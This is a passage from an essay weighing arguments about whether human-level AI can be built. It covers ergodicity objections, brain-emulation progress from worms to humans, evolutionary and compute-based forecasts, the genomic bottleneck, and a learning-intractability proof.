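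Their evidence for the fourth step is that drugs and psychiatric illness disturb only part of the brain's activity and still impair how people think and act. This shows that a brain needs most of its own processes in working order, but not that a different machine needs a counterpart for each of them. An electric car, for example, runs without the spark plugs that a petrol car needs.

### Ergodicity and learning from the past

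The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one die 10,000 times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling 10,000 dice once each.

Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a bet, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%. The average wealth of a very large crowd of players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If everyone starts with $100, a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while the average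 is about $13,000 because a few players have won enormous amounts.

A machine-learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on a set of examples. Its low error rate reliably predicts later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case occur with the same frequencies. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing cases unlike the earlier ones, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate and a program that did well on its examples may do badly later.

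The betting example doesn't support this conclusion. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the coin and the payoffs are the same in every round. A program that watched a few hundred rounds could estimate the odds and work out that staking only a quarter of one's wealth each time typically gains about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate something like this objection and warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. If so, it can't establish anything about learning in those systems. The conclusion depends on the distribution changing over time, which is different from being non-ergodic.

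The situations that people face do change, and Landgrebe and Smith are right that a low error rate on past examples doesn't guarantee that a program will work in new ones. People have no such guarantee from their past experience either, but they manage because new situations usually resemble old ones in ways that matter. For example, a doctor whose patient has an unfamiliar combination of illnesses still knows what kidneys do. The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't settle how much a program can carry over from one situation to another, which has to be found out by testing programs.

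### How brains cope with open environments

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they hold that the human brain has this ability. They also hold that the brain is entirely physical. It follows from these views that at least one physical mechanism copes with an open environment without an adequate mathematical model of it, since they think no such model exists.

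They would probably answer that a brain can do without a model but a computer can't, because a computer only carries out a mathematical model. That answer uses "model" in two senses. Every program is a piece of mathematics, but it doesn't have to predict the world it operates in. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. They might add that the brain is not a fixed mechanism, because experience keeps changing it. But a program can also change its own settings as it runs. Whether engineers can find good enough rules for those changes is a separate question.

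The argument would also rule out machines that people already build. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems. The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, reviewed the first edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that their own examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers. People build both without a complete mathematical analysis of either.

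### A perfect copy or a competent machine

Rapaport's main reply is that Landgrebe and Smith demand too much of machines. Their book treats emulation of the human brain as the only route to human-level technology. Rapaport says most AI researchers aim only for simulation, which, unlike emulation, can use any method that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. He adds that a machine has to fall within the range of human ability, not match any particular person. The book also demands that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have that reliability, and people also miss puns and respond badly in emergencies.

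Landgrebe and Smith make a similar demand in their 2026 paper. They argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. No person meets this standard. Neither a good surgeon nor an exact simulation of one could forecast the next patient's injuries.

In their book they also argue that an approximate model will fail because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". But growing errors, like noise in a real brain, can make behaviour unpredictable without making it less intelligent. A weather simulation departs from the real weather within a few weeks, but it still produces realistic storms.

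Landgrebe and Smith would probably reply that realistic behaviour is not enough, and that a machine with only a partial model will go wrong as soon as something really new happens. They accept that language models are useful partial models, for example because they produce mostly correct grammar. Experiments would have to show how often such a machine goes wrong, and whether it does so more often than a person. A proof of impossibility would make these experiments unnecessary, but Rapaport argues that their book does not contain one.

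Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith's evidence shows only that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, not that nobody ever could, as they claim. The proof that no program can solve the halting problem derives a contradiction from assuming that such a program exists. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. They argue instead that modelling complex systems would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled one out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus.

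A machine that doesn't model a brain may not need such a revolution. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough, which ignores rockets. The 2026 paper suggests how Landgrebe and Smith would respond. Defenders of neural networks cite a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. They also doubt that intelligent behaviour is a stable function that a network could learn. On this view, a machine that ignores the brain still has to learn intelligence from data, and the data will always be inadequate.

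They are right about the theorem, and it is the best part of their case. But it concerns how hard a solution is to find. It gives a reason to expect difficulty and falls well short of showing that no machine will ever succeed.

### What a copy requires

Whether anyone can obtain a brain's parameters is partly an experimental question, and biologists have been working on it since the 1970s. They first need a wiring map, or connectome. To make one, they preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

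The map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. It leaves out most of what determines how the neurons behave, including their ion channels and receptors. Researchers either infer these properties or record living neurons, often by making the cells glow when calcium enters them. This method covers many cells but is too slow to catch every spike. As of 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling the individual cells apart, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the source of most of these figures:

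| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Hundreds at most |

### The worm

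In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and his colleagues published a map of the neural wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not trace the neurons, so they did it by hand with coloured pens on printed photographs. They pieced the map together from several worms. It contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles.

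Forty years later, nobody has a computer model that does everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated body that crawls. In the version its members described in 2018, the simulated neurons sent commands to the body but received nothing back. In BAAIWorm, which another group published in 2024, signals travel both ways. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. But its builders could check only five of the neurons individually against electrical recordings, and they adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, and it doesn't learn or show any of the worm's other behaviours.

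The worm is harder to model than its size suggests. Many of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, so a model has to reproduce the strength of each signal. As many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch.

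Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, without modelling the biology. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The results suggest that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

An online guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 summarises the sceptics' view as "Still no convincing digital worm." The worm is the best evidence Landgrebe and Smith could cite, because a complete map of one of the simplest nervous systems has not led to a working copy. However, researchers can name many of the measurements they lack. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed to measure how every neuron responds to its inputs by stimulating the cells systematically, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. Until someone does this, the worm's example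 can't show whether the missing parameters are impossible to obtain or just haven't been collected yet.

### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult female fly, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and checking its work took 33 person-years, or about 19 minutes per neuron.

Philip Shiu and his colleagues used the map to build a model of more than 127,400 neurons. They modelled every cell as the same simple integrate-and-fire unit, set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used each neuron's predicted transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. They tuned only one number, the effect of a single synapse, so that stimulating the neurons that taste sugar would make a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.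 The model then predicted which other neurons take part in feeding and in grooming the antennae, and 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Shiu is an author of the report that gives the 91% figure, though other researchers have since built on the model.

This result counts against the claim that a brain model must include the whole system to work. Shiu's group left out dendrites, electrical junctions, most chemical signalling and all spontaneous activity, and never measured any fly's starting state, yet most of the model's predictions were right. But the model had no body, and it predicted only which neurons drive two simple behaviours, which is much less than reproducing a fly's behaviour.

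In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons and placed the network in a simulated body. They kept Shiu's settings but used a newer map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They tested the simulated fly in nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour behind walls, and it reached 95% of the sources. It reached 18% when they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, and 2% when they switched off its senses and replayed its own leg commands from a slightly different starting direction.

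The wiring clearly matters, but it contributes less than the 95% suggests. Two hand-written rules connect the network to the body. One compares the odour on the left and right and calculates the turn, while the network supplies a signal for how strongly to approach or avoid. In a simpler arena, Minnick and colleagues removed the brain region that produces this signal, and the fly found no odour sources. They then fixed the signal by hand at roughly its normal value, and the fly found every source again. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the wiring computes the turn.

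Their tests also revealed gaps in the map. Of 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, seven behaved as expected. In the simulation, the neuron that triggers escape failed to activate its target muscle neuron because the real connection is mainly an electrical junction, which the map doesn't show. Any odour activated 68% of the cells that normally encode smells, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly. As a result, the simulated fly learned to avoid an odour even when the punishment signal came without that odour. To make it learn properly, Minnick and colleagues had to weaken one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

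They avoided training the network because training can hide what the wiring contributes. In an earlier experiment, other researchers connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body through a trained decoder, and the body still walked like a fly. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a walking controller with the fly's wiring built into it, but training, not just the wiring, may explain how well it walks. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes another simulated fly, which the company Eon Systems demonstrated in March 2026. It walks and grooms but cannot form a memory, because its synapses never change.

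Computing power is not what holds these projects back. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a network with 166,700 fly neurons running on a single reprogrammable chip.

### The mouse

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses. The largest map comes from the MICrONS project, which covered a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal over 14 sessions, then sliced the same tissue to map it. The data therefore show both how the cells connect and what they do, and anyone trying to infer one from the other needs both. By January 2025, people had fully checked just over 1,700 of the axons.

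The most accurate model of mouse visual cortex does not use the wiring map. Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, and it predicts how individual neurons will respond to films the mice have not yet seen. In Rapaport's terms, the network simulates the cortex but does not emulate it, because nothing in the network has to correspond to the real wiring.

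Larger models rely on statistics about wiring. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, built a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons. Its researchers had no connectome, so they placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected those whose branches came close together, and removed connections until the density seemed realistic. The model's activity resembled recordings in several respects. But as with the crab's stomach circuit, different settings can produce similar activity, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the model's settings were correct.

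In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that the model has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections between regions, not from the complete wiring of any one mouse. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called it a technical milestone that shows such simulations can run given enough computing power. That is a much smaller achievement than the headline suggests. The model's size, like Hala Point's neuron count, is no evidence that it could find food or recognise another mouse.

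The estimated cost of a complete map of a mouse brain's wiring is falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that one would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the leader of the 2025 report, now puts it at about five years and $100 million. Researchers can swell tissue to 20 times its normal size and photograph it with ordinary light, label neurons with distinct combinations of proteins, and leave much of the checking to AI. If the newer estimate is right, researchers will soon be able to map a mammal's complete wiring, which is one of the things they can't yet obtain.

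### Human-scale simulations

The largest detailed map of human tissue covers about a cubic millimetre of cortex, which surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but people had checked only 104 of the cells in the first release. Imaging a whole brain this way within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

Simulations have reached human scale, although maps of the brain's connections are still far smaller. In 2021 Tadashi Yamazaki's group reported a model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, running 578 times slower than real time. It produced firing rates like those seen in animals during a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. Wenlian Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 GPUs, 65 to 119 times slower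 than real time. They used brain scans to set how strongly each small region connected to the others, and filled in individual connections at random. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a scan of someone judging pictures. The model's activity could help predict how people rated the pictures' emotional content, with a correlation of 0.66, but the model could not have described a picture or done any other task that a person does.

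More recently, Markus Diesmann's team at the Jülich Research Centre showed that a network as large as the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, can run on the German supercomputer JUPITER. Diesmann expects large networks to do things that small ones can't. But the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny objects that "we can't make simulations of the brain", only simulations of its size (Tangermann, *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*). Nowotny is right about the existing models. Their builders know roughly how many connections each region has, but not which neurons those connections join or how strong the connections are, and a person's skills and memories depend on those details.

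The evidence therefore supports Landgrebe and Smith if they mean that nobody can now copy a particular person's brain. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues, which also concludes that measurement limits such copies more than computing power does. Electron microscopy generally needs dead tissue, so it can't follow changes in a living brain, and scanners that work on living people can't show individual synapses. Zhang's group expects researchers to combine detailed maps of small samples with scans of the whole brain. Stanford researchers plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), which also reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

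The Asimov Press essay predicts the first human brain emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says it will eventually happen. But the 2025 report concludes that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible. The forecasts therefore depend on scientists learning to work out what neurons do from their structure and chemistry alone. Nobody can yet do this reliably, even for the 302 neurons of a worm.

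## Whether engineers can find what evolution found

Engineers who cannot copy a brain have to find their own design, and they cannot tell how long the search will take just from knowing that a working design exists. But evolution produced human intelligence without foresight and without aiming at it, so many people conclude that engineers, who have both foresight and an aim, should manage it too.

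### Chalmers's evolutionary argument

Chalmers states this reasoning as two premises and a conclusion. As in his emulation argument, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries.

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

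Few biologists would dispute the first premise. Chalmers supports the second by arguing that evolution produced human-level intelligence without using any intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

He also lists ways to resist the argument. Evolution may have had help from a superior intelligence, relied on a nonmechanical process, required a history too complicated to reproduce, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To address these doubts, he adds to both premises the condition that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". The second premise is then easier to accept, because it no longer covers cases in which evolution needed a miracle. But someone who suspects extraordinary luck can now reject the first premise instead. The revision clarifies the argument but adds no evidence about luck.

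Chalmers finds the revised premise plausible. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is much weaker evidence for that premise than it seems, though it is the obvious reason to agree with him.

### Why evolution's success is weak evidence

People can only find themselves on a planet where observers evolved. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) argue in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the evolutionary argument does not account for this selection effect.

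Suppose a million planets have life, and intelligence appears on half of them if it is easy to evolve but on only one if it is hard. An outsider who chose one of these planets at random and found intelligent life there would have excellent evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because the discovery is 500,000 times more likely in that case (a probability of 0.5 compared with 0.000001).

Every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, however rarely that happens, so we can't treat Earth as a planet chosen at random. If intelligence is easy to evolve, 500,000 civilisations would find this, and if it is hard, probably only one or so would. The same would be true of any civilisation in Shulman and Bostrom's own hard scenario, which is far more extreme, with intelligence appearing on one in 10^1000 planets with life.

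How much anyone can conclude from this depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers of some relevant kind, such as members of civilisations. Every member of a civilisation has an evolved past under either hypothesis, so if the two hypotheses were equally likely before we considered our own past, they remain equally likely.

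Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. The easy hypothesis predicts 500,000 times as many civilisations, so the odds become 500,000 to 1 in its favour, which rescues the evolutionary argument. But the assumption leads to strong conclusions from almost no evidence. Anyone who accepts it and thinks there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them has to become certain that it does. In the extreme scenario, the assumption would outweigh biological evidence that was a trillion trillion times more likely if intelligence were hard to evolve than if it were easy. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find this objectionable, and they look for evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption.

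### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

An observer's own ancestors must have evolved everything that intelligence requires, but other animals need not have, so they can provide evidence that the selection effect doesn't bias. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. We could exist without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

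The same reasoning applies to animal intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools. So complex learning was probably not extraordinarily difficult to evolve once simple nervous systems existed.

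This evidence doesn't cover the first or last steps towards human-level intelligence. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, so they can't show whether nervous systems were easy to evolve. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes are a precedent, because animals with very different eyes build them with the same family of proteins, inherited from a common ancestor. As for the last steps, no other species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence. An octopus's brain might work in a way that could never be extended that far, much as a chess program can play superbly without being a step towards anything else. But the absence of a second species isn't strong evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans already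 occupy the niche, and all other hominins are extinct.

Shulman and Bostrom find more evidence in the timing. Intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, which is most of the time the planet will be habitable. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this counts against easy evolution. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier. There is no particular reason for its usual timescale to match the lifetime of a star, so the remaining possibility is that it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable.

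Robin Hanson compared the process to picking locks by trial and error. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open several locks in order, and we hear only about the burglars who succeed. A lock that would normally take a million years takes a successful burglar a fraction of an hour, about as long as a lock that would normally take ten hours. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these times about how difficult the hard locks were, but we can learn something about how many there were, since a burglar with many hard locks will usually finish just before the hour is up.

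The mathematics is simple. If evolution has to get through *n* hard steps one after another, the chance that it finishes by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Among planets that succeed before their time *T* runs out, the share that had already succeeded by time *t* is therefore:

(t / T)^n

Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, and intelligence appeared after 80% of that time, with about 1.1 billion years left. If intelligence required three hard steps, it would appear this early on 51% of the planets where it evolves (0.8^3). With seven steps the figure would be 21%, with twenty about 1%, and with a hundred about one in five billion. Intelligence therefore probably did not require dozens of hard steps. Because hard steps are usually hundreds of millions of years apart, Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one occurred in the six million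 years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

They conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without destroying it. That seems right, but the evidence from timing limits only the number of hard steps, and any one of them could be arbitrarily improbable. The fossil record would look the same even if the step from an apelike mind to a human one was extremely unlikely. Brain anatomy gives a small reason to doubt that it was, since the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size.

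Even if intelligence evolved easily, it doesn't follow that engineers will find it easy to build. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this step needs evidence about engineers, which the history of life cannot provide. They add that someone with enough confidence in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument at all. If intelligence was hard to evolve, it also doesn't follow that engineers will find it hard to build. No animal has evolved wheels on an axle, but people made them thousands of years ago, and people can study a finished brain, which evolution could not do.

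### A second, a lifetime and a billion years

Researchers can estimate how hard the search is from the amount of computation it took to produce human intelligence the first time, though that amount depends on what they count. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used several such amounts to forecast when companies could afford to train a transformative AI system.

If running a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the amount that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, then one second takes 10^15 FLOPs. A person who learns for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, uses:

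10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOPs

For evolution, Cotra estimated the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that lived during the roughly one billion years since neurons first appeared, and got about 10^41 FLOPs. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so this assumes that all the animals alive at any one time together performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s.

AI developers now seldom publish how much computation they use for training. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, one of the largest figures for any model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 newer chips. If 100,000 of them each sustained 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 days, the total would be about 9 × 10^26 FLOPs, though both the speed and the time are guesses for illustration.

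| What it covers | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| A brain for one second | 10^15 |
| A brain for 32 years of learning | 10^24 |
| Training Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 |
| Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene for a year, at peak speed | about 6 × 10^28 |
| All nervous systems for a billion years | about 10^41 |

Training runs have therefore used several hundred times the lifetime figure. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime would take 10^26 FLOPs, which is less than Grok 4's training used. The two data centres in the table would need more than a trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOPs, the figure for evolution.

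Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012. They allowed 10^24 neurons for all the insects alive at one time, raised the total to 10^25 to cover other animals, and asked how fast a computer would have to be to repeat a billion years of this activity in one year. They published a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but their inputs for the low end multiply to about 10^34. A year at 10^34 FLOP/s comes to 3 × 10^41 FLOPs, which is close to Cotra's total. The agreement is not very impressive, because both depend on rough counts of small animals and on how much computation a neuron needs.

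Engineers would not have to repeat all of this. Much of natural selection went towards things like resisting parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. An engineer could select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, but they have no basis for choosing between these figures. Bringing 10^41 FLOPs down to what the two data centres can do in a year takes about 12 powers of ten, so a saving of 5 would leave the project infeasible, while a saving of 25 would bring it within reach of a single chip.

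The estimates could also be too low, for two reasons. They cover nervous systems but not the bodies and environments in which those systems evolved, which a simulation would have to provide in some form. They also assume that Earth was a typical planet. If intelligence appears on only one in a million planets with life, rerunning evolution would take about a million attempts on average, or 10^47 FLOPs.

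### Yudkowsky's criticism of biological comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI, argued against this whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He mainly objects that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is hardly any guide to how much the other needs. Similarly, the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody could have worked out from this how much power an AI data centre would draw.

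He also argued that the amount of computation needed for AI falls whenever someone finds a better method. Whoever builds human-level AI will probably use methods that today's forecasters don't know about, so a forecast that assumes present methods will give the wrong amount of computation and the wrong date. He regarded Cotra's report as a more elaborate version of the mistake Moravec had made decades earlier.

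Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the estimates mainly as bounds. If a search as enormous as evolution's would certainly be enough, and cleverer methods could only reduce the computation needed, then human-level AI should not arrive long after people can afford such a search. Cotra herself gave about two thirds of the weight in her forecast to estimates between the lifetime and evolution figures. These extrapolate from the computation used to train existing neural networks to the amount needed to train one that uses about as much computation as a brain.

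Karnofsky's use of the figures is more defensible than deriving a date from any one of them, but the upper bound is weaker than it sounds. It holds only if evolution was not exceptionally lucky, an assumption that Shulman and Bostrom showed is hard to support. And 10^41 FLOPs is so far out of reach that the bound is consistent with almost any date in this century or the next.

The example of Google's language model PaLM supports Yudkowsky. PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs to train in 2022, more than twice the estimate for a human lifetime of learning, and it was nowhere near able to do a person's job. Either the methods of 2022 needed more computation than a brain does, or they could not do the job with any amount of computation. The lifetime estimate still supports a more modest claim. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, then at least one way of learning reaches human-level intelligence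 with about 10^24 FLOPs, given a human body, a human upbringing and whatever the brain knows how to do at birth.

### What fits in the genome

The brain's starting point at birth comes largely from the genome, and the genome is small. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each holds 2 bits because it has four possibilities. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, about as much as an hour of video.

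A list of the brain's connections would be much longer. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the comparison in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). At 37 bits for each receiving neuron, a list covering 10^14 synapses would take:

10^14 × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if every base pair described wiring. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. The genome cannot specify the connections one by one, so it must contain compact rules for growing them, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type", and experience has to determine much of the rest. The argument applies only to large brains. The worm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 100 million base pairs, or 25 megabytes, which is far more than the 10 kilobytes or so needed to list its several thousand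 connections.

People draw opposite conclusions from the bottleneck. Optimists about AI are encouraged that the recipe for a human brain is so short. If less than a gigabyte can specify a system that learns to do physics, engineers may only need to find a fairly simple learning procedure and give it enough experience.

Zador emphasised how much animals can do without learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. In his view, most of what animals do comes from wiring rules that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. Training an artificial network would then correspond to evolution and individual learning combined, and the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOPs would leave out evolution's contribution, which is most of the total.

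Zador and three colleagues, Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi and Alexei Koulakov, later tested whether compact rules can encode useful skills. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), they used a small artificial network as the "genome" for a larger one. The small network took labels for any two units of the larger network and calculated the weight of the connection between them. This compressed several standard networks by several powers of ten, and the networks built from the compressed rules sometimes performed nearly as well before any training as fully trained ones. For the harder tasks, the rules also helped new networks learn related tasks. The tasks were far simpler than anything that requires human intelligence, but the experiment shows that a short description can encode a great deal of ability.

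A short recipe can still be hard to find. There are 2^(6 × 10^9) possible sequences as long as the human genome, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. Even a safe's 20-digit code, which fits in nine bytes, is hard to find by guessing. The difficulty of a search depends on whether partial success shows the searcher where to look next, as it does when a slightly better eye helps an animal survive. We can't tell from the size of the genome whether intelligence can be reached through small improvements of this kind.

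The figure of 750 megabytes also leaves out much of what it takes to build a brain. A genome does nothing without a living cell to read it. The cell supplies thousands of kinds of working molecules, and physics and chemistry do much of the construction without instructions from the genome. A programmer who wanted to grow a brain on a computer would have to write rules for all of that, which could take far more than a gigabyte. The figure also covers only the instructions for making a newborn, who would still have to learn from experience and from other people before being able to do a job.

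On the other hand, much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and a large part of it has no known function. Natural selection seems to preserve only around a tenth of the sequence, so the useful instructions for a brain may take up less than 100 megabytes. The genome argument therefore supports a fairly narrow but solid conclusion, that nobody has to specify a brain's connections individually to get human intelligence.

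### A theorem against learning human behaviour

If intelligence comes from compact rules and learning, engineers might hope to produce it by training a program on examples of what people do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that this is intractable, meaning that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that a program which behaves like a person exists.

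They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as her time allows. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with something a person did in it. She also has a limit, *K*, on the length of her program. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. For example, if there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are suitable in each situation, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If situations are 1,000 bits long and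 the margin is 1/*n*, a program passes in this example by picking a suitable behaviour 1.1% of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues also make the task easier for Dr. Ingenia in other ways. Her data contain no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and it needs to work only with some small but non-negligible probability. They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real one must be at least as hard. Here a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*^3, and intractable otherwise.

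The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. In the puzzle, someone supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions about computation.
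3. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a tractable method of learning. Someone could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and it would return a program.
4. They could then test the program on new strings. If it did clearly better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If it failed again and again, there would almost certainly be none.
5. This would solve the puzzle tractably, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method.

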